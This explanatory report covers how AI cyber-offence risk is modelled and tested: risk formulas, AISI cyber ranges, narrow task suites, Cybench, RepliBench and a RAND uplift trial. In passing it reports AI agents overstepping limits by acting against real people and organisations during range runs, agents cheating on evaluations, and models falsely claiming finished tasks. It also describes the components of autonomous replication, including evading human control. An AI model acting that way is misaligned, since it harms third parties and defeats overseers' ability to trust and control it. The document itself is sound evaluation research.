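Developers typically set a threshold for each dangerous capability, test the model, and add safeguards if it crosses one. SaferAI began from a criticism of this practice. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can calculate how much the safeguards reduce it. They also object that developers judge capabilities without considering how they interact.

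The imaginary models show why the second objection matters. If the threshold were 60% for each capability, model A would cross the one for exploiting software and model B would cross neither, yet model B is more dangerous in the attack that needs both capabilities. The objection applies a little less to OpenAI, which considers autonomy together with cyber capability but mostly applies its other thresholds separately.

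Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios from combinations of attacker, target and method. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. For each scenario, they estimated the expected annual loss in dollars as the product of four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

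Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in the expected loss. If AI increases the number of attackers by 50%, their attempts by 20%, their chance of success by 50% and the damage by 10%, the expected loss almost triples. To measure how much each factor contributes, the researchers compare logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Here, the number of attackers and the chance of success each account for 37% of the increase, attempts for 17% and damage for 9%.

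The chance of success comes from the steps of the attack. Murray and colleagues took these from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 goals, or "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They included only tactics whose failure would defeat the attack, so an attack needs every tactic in its model. Where a tactic covers several techniques, they combined these in one of three ways:

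- **AND:** the attacker needs every technique, and the chances multiply.
- **OR:** any technique is enough and the attacker can try them all. For two independent techniques, the formula is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which is another way to write one minus the product of the failures.
- **CHOICE:** any technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

CHOICE can give a very different answer from OR, though the two are easy to confuse. If the attacker picks one route at random, the chance of success is the average of the routes' success rates, weighted by how often attackers pick each one. With model A, an attacker who can try both routes succeeds 92% of the time, while one who must pick a single route, and picks social engineering 70% of the time, succeeds 41% of the time.

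The researchers combine all this in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. A model's benchmark scores, at the top of the diagram, affect the chance of success at each step and can also affect the other three factors. For each step, experts estimate the chance of success given success at the previous step and a particular benchmark result. This partly solves the problem of dependence, because the estimates are conditional and the chances of success at steps that rely on the same benchmark rise together. Conditioning on only the previous step is exact if nobody can reach that step without completing all the earlier ones. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, real attacks do not always follow the order of the catalogue, so this simplification may introduce some error.

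The scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They estimated how each risk factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and made a second round of estimates.

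The researchers saved some effort by not asking about factors whose chance of success was already at least 85% without AI. This loses little because, by the formula for perfecting a step, even perfect AI could multiply the chance of a successful attack by at most 1/0.85 through one such step, an increase of about 18%.

Nine experts could not make thousands of estimates, so for the nine-scenario results the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate five imaginary experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

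A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It turned each estimate into a range of possible values, some more likely than others. It picked an expert at random, drew one value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the annual loss, repeating these steps many times. The resulting distribution of possible losses preserved the experts' uncertainty, which multiplying their best guesses would have hidden.

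### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were much higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. These last estimates may be the better guide to models like Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software.

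The result of seven out of nine does not show how common such increases are among cyberattacks in general, because the researchers left out scenarios in which they did not expect AI to make a noticeable difference.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated risk fell. Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another part is a statistical artefact. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

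average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI ranges from 100 to 900 attackers, with a most likely value of 200 and an average of 300. If a simulated expert then gives a range of 150 to 250 for attackers with AI and keeps the same most likely value, the average is 200. The number of attackers then appears to fall by a third. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages in this way.

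None of the four factors was the main cause of higher risk in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract the police. AI helped most with three attack steps, which were gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this varied widely between scenarios.

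The model of attacks on large infrastructure came closest to a classic bottleneck. The simulated experts judged that 2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. If an attack requires every step and one step blocks it, progress on the others has little effect until AI can do the blocking step. The risk can then rise quickly.

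### How far to trust the estimates

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the disagreement between the simulated and human experts supports that advice. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected far larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other scenarios are probably too low as well.

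The human experts also disagreed among themselves, especially about quantities and harder benchmark tasks. One gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor, regardless of difficulty. Another gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of the value for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. With only nine experts, slips like these can noticeably affect the result.

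Each step in the models either succeeds or fails, so the models leave out partial success, such as stealing some of the files. They also leave out steps that improve an attacker's chances without being essential. If an attack uses the same tactic several times, experts give one probability for all the uses together, even though an attacker who has found a method that works can often repeat it.

The narrow choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem for comparing capabilities, because two benchmark scores stand in for every skill in all nine attacks. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, yet the largest estimated increase was for phishing, which depends on it. The experts had to infer a model's skill at deceiving people from its skill with software. That inference would work for model B, which is equally good at both, but would be badly wrong for model A. If both models had the same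 benchmark scores, the network would assign them the same risk in every scenario, because the combination rules can only distinguish models by capabilities that are measured separately.

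## Testing capabilities in a chain of dependent steps

When every step of an attack is necessary, the most direct test is to have a model carry out the whole attack in a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds such simulations and calls them cyber ranges. A model that completes a range can evidently combine the capabilities involved, but a failure is harder to interpret because the run ends at the first step the model can't get past.

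### How testers build a chain

A chained test needs a starting state, a goal and a series of steps that each produce something the next one requires. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the model starts on a corporate network without login details and has to reach a protected database. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. AISI counts 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

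Designers also have to record which steps depend on which. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of whole attack scenarios, does this with attack trees, which are diagrams showing what an attacker must already have before each step. Irregular says that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in order or to fix their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. But these failures suggest that such tests overestimate it, since a model that passes each task separately but can't combine them looks more dangerous than it is.

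Testers score partial progress at milestones because, if they recorded only whether the model reached the goal, a run that failed at step 2 would look the same as one that failed at step 31. AISI counts completed steps, and its progress chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* marks nine milestones between the first look around the network and full control of it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that the models tested received feedback on whether they had completed the whole task, but not on partial progress.

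Each run has a budget, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. It also repeats the test, typically ten times for a recent model, because the same model can finish one run and stall early in the next.

### The product rule

If the steps are independent and a model has the same chance, p, of completing each one, its chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. A model completes a 32-step chain about 52% of the time if its chance per step is 98%, but only about 19% of the time if it is 95%.

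| Success per step | Completes all 32 steps | Average steps completed | Chain length it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 14 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 31.5 | 693 steps |

The last column is n = ln(0.5) / ln(p), the solution to pⁿ = 0.5. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. An improvement from 98% to 99% looks small on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of the chain that the model can complete half the time.

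Real steps are not equally hard. Suppose a model completes 31 of the 32 steps 99.5% of the time and the remaining one only 20% of the time. It completes the whole chain in 17% of runs, close to the 19% for a model that is 95% reliable at every step. The average number of steps completed depends heavily on where the hard step falls. It is about 8 if the hard step is step 4, and about 27 if it is step 29. To find a bottleneck, testers need to know how many runs stopped at each step.

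### Recovery and accumulated errors

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact success rate for the whole chain only if each rate is conditional on success in the earlier steps. Testers who assume a fixed rate or measure each step in isolation can therefore get a badly wrong estimate.

A model is much more likely to complete a chain of steps if it can retry the ones it fails. A model that succeeds in 80% of attempts at each step, and gets only one attempt per step, completes a 32-step chain in fewer than one in a thousand runs. If it notices its failures and can try each step twice, its success rate per step rises to 96% and it completes 27% of runs. With three attempts per step, it completes 77%. The figures for retries assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, so they are too high for a model that lacks the necessary idea and keeps repeating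 the same mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, compared samples of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4 did.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

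Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the conversation caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors. Larger models were just as prone to this further decline, but models that reason before answering were not.

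Current models reason before answering, so past errors may affect them less in today's ranges. Ranges also differ from the adding task because a wrong answer rarely counts as a completed step, so the model usually has to try again with the failed attempt still in its context. Still, the experiment shows that, at least for models that answer immediately, evaluators can't assume a model will be as accurate on the thirtieth step as on the first.

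### From steps to minutes

Steps are an awkward unit of task length because designers decide where one ends and the next begins. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a human would take. He reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one day would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks, since doubling the length squares the success rate.

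Under this model, which assumes a constant failure rate, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. However, METR's paper reports that across AI models, the 80% lengths were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths.

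Ord has since given up the hypothesis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his newer view that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". On this view, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. On a range, models that get past the early steps would then have a better chance of finishing than the product rule suggests.

Zhao shows that the data don't establish this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a constant 30% chance on a hard one, and that half the tasks are easy. The agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. Its survival rate therefore appears to rise from 60% in the first hour to 75% in the second, although the rate is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in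 a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that when the 80% length is less than a quarter of the 50% length, a curve of the kind METR fits is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Running each task several times provides some of the missing information, since runs of the same task will tend to have the same result if tasks differ greatly in difficulty. But Zhao points out a further assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, he asked for twice as many steps, and accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists that the models had to consult appeared to be the largest cause.

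This means that a step in a chained test can become harder simply because it is part of a long task. Multiplying success rates from short, isolated versions of the steps would overestimate a model's chance of completing the chain. The evidence comes from a synthetic task, so the size of the effect in a cyber range is unknown.

### The first completed ranges

No model completed The Last Ones until April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

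AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at a different point in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed both ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | No completion |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | No completion |
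| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (first reported as 2) | No completion |

The rise from three to six completions is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more plausible. AISI concludes that estimates of what the best models can do may change without a new model release, so a result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

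The number of steps in a chain is a poor guide to its difficulty. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but the newer checkpoint completed it half as often as The Last Ones, which has 32. If all steps within a range were equally hard, the checkpoint's results would imply a success rate per step of about 98% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower.

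The April results also allow a rough check of the product rule. If the success rate were the same at every step, Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply a rate of 97.6% per step and 4.6 completions in ten runs, but it managed three. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply 95.3% per step and 2.2 completions, but it managed none. We would expect both shortfalls if some of the later steps were unusually hard. However, even with a constant success rate, results that low would occur by chance about 25% of the time for Mythos Preview and 9% for Opus 4.6.

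The token budget also affects these scores. In April, Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared five models on the same range and found that three were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the later Mythos Preview checkpoint, had levelled off. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability and that the later checkpoint had little left to complete.

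The token budget is especially important in a chain because all the steps share it. Spread over 32 steps, 100 million tokens is about 3 million per step, and a model that uses 60 million on the first ten has less than 2 million for each of the rest. It may then fail step 25 for lack of tokens, even though it could have completed that step with a full budget. In separate work with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in cyber testing, and solved some tasks for the first time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that the budget affects how fast the best models appear to be improving.

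### A range without a planned route

The Last Ones has a planted route and few defences. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), these two OpenAI models reached the goal each time a run finished, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

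Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. Its typical run took much longer than the five hours in that headline, with a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solution. The models received only the final objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

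Removing the planted route makes the test more realistic but harder to score. Designers can't list 32 steps in advance if they don't know how the model will reach the goal. They can still set milestones at points that every route should pass through, as long as the range enforces them. On Zero Energy, a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outer machines, so they could skip a stage that the designers had meant to require.

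Mistakes of this kind limit what testers can conclude from a completed chain. If a model reaches step 10 by an unintended shortcut, its success is not evidence that it can do steps 5 to 9. Deliberate cheating has the same effect, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached each milestone before they credit it with the capabilities in between.

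Zero Energy is also easier than many real targets. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off one Windows defence that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. The result is strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they could do so while defenders are watching.

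### Missing data on later steps

If a model never gets past step 4, the test produces no data on step 5. The model might be excellent at step 5 or unable to do it at all. Scoring the later steps as failures would treat missing results as evidence that the model can't do them.

For example, the Cooling Tower range is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but on its first attempt Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before that equipment. AISI therefore warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. When the newer checkpoint completed the range a few weeks later, it could have been better at attacking industrial systems or only better at reaching them.

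Even when some runs continue, the number shrinks at each step. Starting with ten runs, the product rule predicts the following:

| Step | Runs that reach it at 98% per step | Runs that reach it at 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 32 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

If the success rate is 95% at each earlier step, only about two runs reach the last step. If the true success rate at the last step is 80%, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 28 percentage points, compared with 13 points for a first step of the same difficulty. Testers would have to start about 49 runs for ten to reach the last step.

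The runs that reach a late step are also unrepresentative. They may have got there through an unusually good early choice that left them more of the budget and a clearer record of the network, so their success rate at step 25 may be higher than a typical run's would be from the same point. The problem is worse when testers compare models. If nine of model A's runs reach step 25 but only two of model B's do, testers are comparing nearly all of A's runs with B's luckiest ones, and B may look better at that step than it is.

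More runs reduce random error but don't remove this selection effect, and they don't help at all if every run stops at step 4. To learn about step 5, testers have to supply the result of step 4 and test step 5 separately.

### Whether failure shows that a model is safe

When a model fails a range, one simple argument is that it cannot cause the harm, because the harm requires completing the whole chain. This argument is most persuasive when the range is easier than the real target. A model that can't take over a network without defenders is unlikely to take over the same network by the same route when defenders are present. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is informative for this reason, particularly if the configuration mistake gave it the same head start as the two models that succeeded.

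The first premise often fails because an attacker can take another route. A model with a 10% chance on each of three independent routes has a 27% chance of succeeding on at least one. A range with a single planted route would measure only the 10% chance. AISI did not plant the routes that the two Astra models found through Zero Energy, so no list of planned steps would have included them. Some harm can also occur before the final step, as when an intruder steals confidential files halfway through without ever controlling the whole network.

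The second premise depends on how well the testers brought out the model's abilities and how many times they tried. AISI expects that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve results on Zero Energy. The number of attempts matters because a model that completes a chain 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten runs in a row. Low success rates can also matter when attackers have many targets. An attacker who succeeds on 2% of attempts and tries a hundred independent targets has an 87% chance of getting into at least one.

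Weak elicitation is a less likely explanation for a low score if the score stops rising as the token budget grows. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of the goal on The Last Ones, so more tokens evidently would not have helped, though better tools or a different scaffold might have.

The largest gap in the argument is that the range tests a model working alone, whereas the harm may come from a person who uses it. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each of 31 steps and 1% of the time at the remaining one would complete the chain alone in about one run in 500. With help from a person who can reliably do that last blocked step, it would complete the chain about 20% of the time. The model's result alone would look like clear evidence of safety, although the model could do nearly all of an attacker's work. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero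 Energy, which would take a different kind of test, such as a simulation with human participants.

A failed chain can still support the narrower claim that this checkpoint, working alone with these tools and this budget, would rarely complete this route. A claim about harm also requires evidence about the other routes and about which steps the attacker in the risk scenario could complete without the model's help.

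### The cost of building and running chains

Running a range costs little compared with what may depend on the result. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the 49 runs in the earlier example would cost about $8,200. Building a range takes more resources than running one. AISI developed Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that adding defenders who detect and counter an attack would make tests significantly more complex and expensive, but they think models have become too capable for simpler settings.

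Because ranges take so much work, testers have few of them. AISI had only two in May 2026, so it used its suite of narrow tasks to estimate how fast models were improving. A few ranges also cover only a few network designs, and running a model on the same range a hundred times doesn't show how it would do on a different design. Models can also go quickly from failing a range to solving it. Within about two months, The Last Ones went from never being completed to being completed six times in ten. Two models already solve Zero Energy every time, so it can't distinguish between them.

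Containing the agents adds to the work. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 range runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, using internet access that the testers had deliberately allowed.

Automation may relieve the shortage of ranges. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that combines isolated, publicly known software flaws into networks, then checks that an attacker can complete the chain. The system produced 1,148 ranges from 287 chains. Models had trouble continuing the attack after gaining entry. They succeeded more often when given more information about the task, and larger networks required more interaction. With hundreds of chains, testers can see whether models stall at the same kind of step in many networks, which they can't learn from two ranges. But the chains are linear and use known flaws, so they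 don't test whether a model can find a route that nobody planned.

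## Testing each capability separately

If every run stops at step 4 of a chain, testers can learn about step 5 only by starting the model there. With separate tests, they apply this idea to every capability and measure each one whether or not the model has passed any other task.

### What separate tests gain

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks that AISI runs alongside its ranges. The tasks test skills such as finding vulnerabilities, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI uses 70 of the tasks for comparisons with older models. Eighteen of these suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years,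 and eight suit experts with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

When tasks are tested separately, five attempts at each task give five results for it, however badly the model does on the others. On a range, the later steps may yield few results or none, because the model may not reach them.

Short tasks are also cheaper to repeat. A run of 100 million tokens on a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task on the narrow tasks that it and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, both solved every time. That figure probably understates the cost of narrow tasks overall, since a model tends to use more tokens on the ones it fails. Even so, the price of one range run covers several narrow tasks on different skills.

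Separate tests also make it easier to find the cause of a failure. AISI points out that when a model stalls on a range, testers can't tell from its progress chart whether it lacked the cyber skill for that step or the ability to plan and act over a long run. They can find out by giving the model the same step by itself. If it succeeds, it has the skill, and something about the long run caused the failure.

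All this depends on a fixed starting state. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Unless testers reset every machine between attempts, the second model's score partly measures the first model's work.

A test of a single capability can be a small puzzle or a simulated network, depending on the skill. Irregular recommends capture-the-flag tasks for narrow skills such as vulnerability discovery. In these tasks, the solver attacks a vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular recommends simulated networks for single skills that make sense only in a network, such as moving from one machine to another, and for whole attacks.

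### Starting the model partway through a chain

Testers can compromise between a chain and a set of unrelated tasks by cutting a chain into pieces and, at the start of each piece, giving the model the correct result of every earlier step. The model still works in the chain's realistic setting, but an early failure no longer prevents testers from measuring later steps.

In December 2025, AISI reported results of this kind for the first three of the nine flags in one of its ranges, testing each flag in isolation. Models were increasingly able to get the easiest flag, but their success rates on the second and third were low. In a chained run, most models would have produced little data on the third flag.

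Anthropic used a similar design in April 2026 to measure how well models exploit known flaws. It gave each model 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered in an old version of Firefox. The model had to choose a promising flaw and build a working exploit, in a set-up without some of the browser's defences. There were five trials for each group, or 250 in total. Claude Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models, but almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 trials were much less varied than they appear.

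When Anthropic then removed the crashes caused by those two flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as the best candidates but couldn't turn them into exploits. Without them, it explored the others more deeply. If this is right, the original test understated Sonnet's skill at exploitation because the model chose good candidates that it couldn't exploit. Testers could separate the skill of choosing a flaw from the skill of exploiting it by assigning a particular flaw in each trial.

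Testing steps separately can also help testers estimate success rates too low to measure directly. Suppose a chain has five steps and a model succeeds at each 40% of the time, so it completes the chain in about 1% of runs. Fifty full runs would have a 60% chance of producing no completions. If the testers instead make 50 attempts at each step and multiply the five success rates, they get an estimate of about 1% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

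The multiplication is valid only if the model does as well on a piece as it would after completing the earlier steps itself. It may do better on the separate piece, because the result it is given is correct and its context is free of the wrong turns that build up during a long run. In Zhao's experiments, the same steps were harder inside a longer task. The model may also do worse, because the testers' summary may leave out useful things it would have learned about the network by doing the earlier work. Designers therefore have to decide how much to hand over. A password alone may be too little, while a full set of expert notes may also give away the next step.

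### Cybench and its two kinds of score

Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's risk models, was an early attempt to score both whole tasks and their parts. Its 40 tasks come from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. Depending on the task, the first human team to solve it took between two minutes and almost 25 hours.

In the unguided mode, a model received only the goal and scored 1 or 0. In the subtask mode, the researchers broke the task into questions, such as which file contains a flaw, and asked them in order. The last question was always the original goal. The model had one chance to answer each question and then moved to the next, whether or not its answer was right.

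In one example, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly. Its second answer named the wrong file, but the third question mentioned the right one, so the mistake did not affect later answers and the model still reached the goal. Later questions could therefore supply the correct answers to earlier ones, as in the intermediate design. The model also kept a memory of recent actions between questions, so the subtasks were not entirely separate tests.

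The subtask mode produced two scores: whether the model reached the goal with this guidance, and the share of all questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Reached the goal unguided | Reached the goal with guidance | Average share of subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

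Different models lead in different columns. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the largest share of subtasks but completed only four of the 40 tasks unguided, compared with seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The small differences in the first two columns mean little, since each model had one attempt at each task and one task counts for 2.5 percentage points. Models also had 15 rounds of action for an unguided task but five for each subtask.

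On the hardest task, no model could carry out the right kind of attack, even when a guiding question pointed to it. Lacking the main idea was therefore not the only obstacle.

Gekker and colleagues recommend the unguided score for assessing risks from autonomous models, and the subtask score where the main worry is a model helping human attackers with specific tasks. An autonomous model has to do everything, including deciding what to do next, so partial success matters little. A person who can do most of an attack may need help with only one step, and a model that fails the whole task may still be able to help with that step.

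This rule works well when the person is skilled, but less well for a novice, because the subtask questions themselves contain expert knowledge. Somebody who doesn't know that the next step is to look for a flaw in the login code won't think to ask the model about it. The average also doesn't show which subtasks the model solved. A score of 47% could come from the easy opening questions, which a skilled attacker could answer alone, or from the difficult later ones. When a scenario involves a model helping a person, testers should report each type of subtask separately and count the ones that the attacker in that scenario can't do alone.

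Cybench no longer distinguishes between the best models on either kind of score. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic could run, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about leading models.

### RepliBench and the parts of autonomous replication

Some harms are hard to test as a whole because a realistic test would have to involve too much of the outside world. One is autonomous replication, in which an AI system creates copies of itself that can spread across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests the components of replication instead.

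The researchers derived the components with a modified form of fault tree analysis. Engineers use this method to work backwards from a failure, such as a reactor losing its cooling, to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. AISI began with successful replication and found that it needs four capabilities:

- obtaining the model's weights from a controlled environment
- getting a copy running on new computers
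- obtaining money or computing power
- keeping access to the new computers and avoiding human control for long periods

They divided each of these further until they reached skills that a single evaluation could measure. This produced 20 evaluations, or task families, containing 65 tasks by the main count (one figure caption gives 86). In one family, the model has to open an account with a simulated cloud provider. In another, it has to deploy a copy of itself across a network, and the copy then has to do the same.

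AISI tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when tested only on their hardest variants. These are "pass@10" scores, which measure the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% chance of success on each to score 50%. This standard is sensible if the model can try again freely, but too generous if one failed attempt would alert a bank or a security team.

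The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting suitable computers. They failed completely at the identity check that financial services require of new customers, and had trouble getting past realistic protections on model weights and setting up lasting copies from scratch. Some failures had little to do with ability, such as when models claimed to have finished tasks without taking any action, ended runs early, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated.

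In December 2025, AISI reported results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were still much better at obtaining money and computing power than at deploying copies and maintaining access.

A newer paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), tests several of these parts together. A single prompt tells an agent to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a language model there, without human help. Milestones record partial progress, from reaching the server to running a copy that answers requests. In the runs with Claude and GPT models, however, the agent copied an openly available model already on its host machine. Those runs come closer to testing replication as a whole than any single RepliBench task, but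 they do not test one of RepliBench's hardest parts, which is getting the agent's own protected weights out of its developer's control.

### RAND's trial with human participants

Testing a model by itself, whole or in parts, doesn't measure how much it helps a person. The research institute RAND measured this directly in a trial that the UK institute commissioned (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND randomly divided 157 people into two roughly equal groups, one with access to AI tools and one without. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

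Participants had eight hours for three challenges: network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The design combined both task structures, because the challenges were separate but each was an attack chain with a series of questions. The researchers compared results across skill levels, including novices and people with a technical background.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five points for technical participants. Most uplift estimates were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising in a trial of this size. If novices made up half the participants, the groups with and without AI each contained about 39 of them. With completion rates near 50%, the difference between those groups would have to exceed about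 22 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These figures were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they include only people who finished. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, they would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

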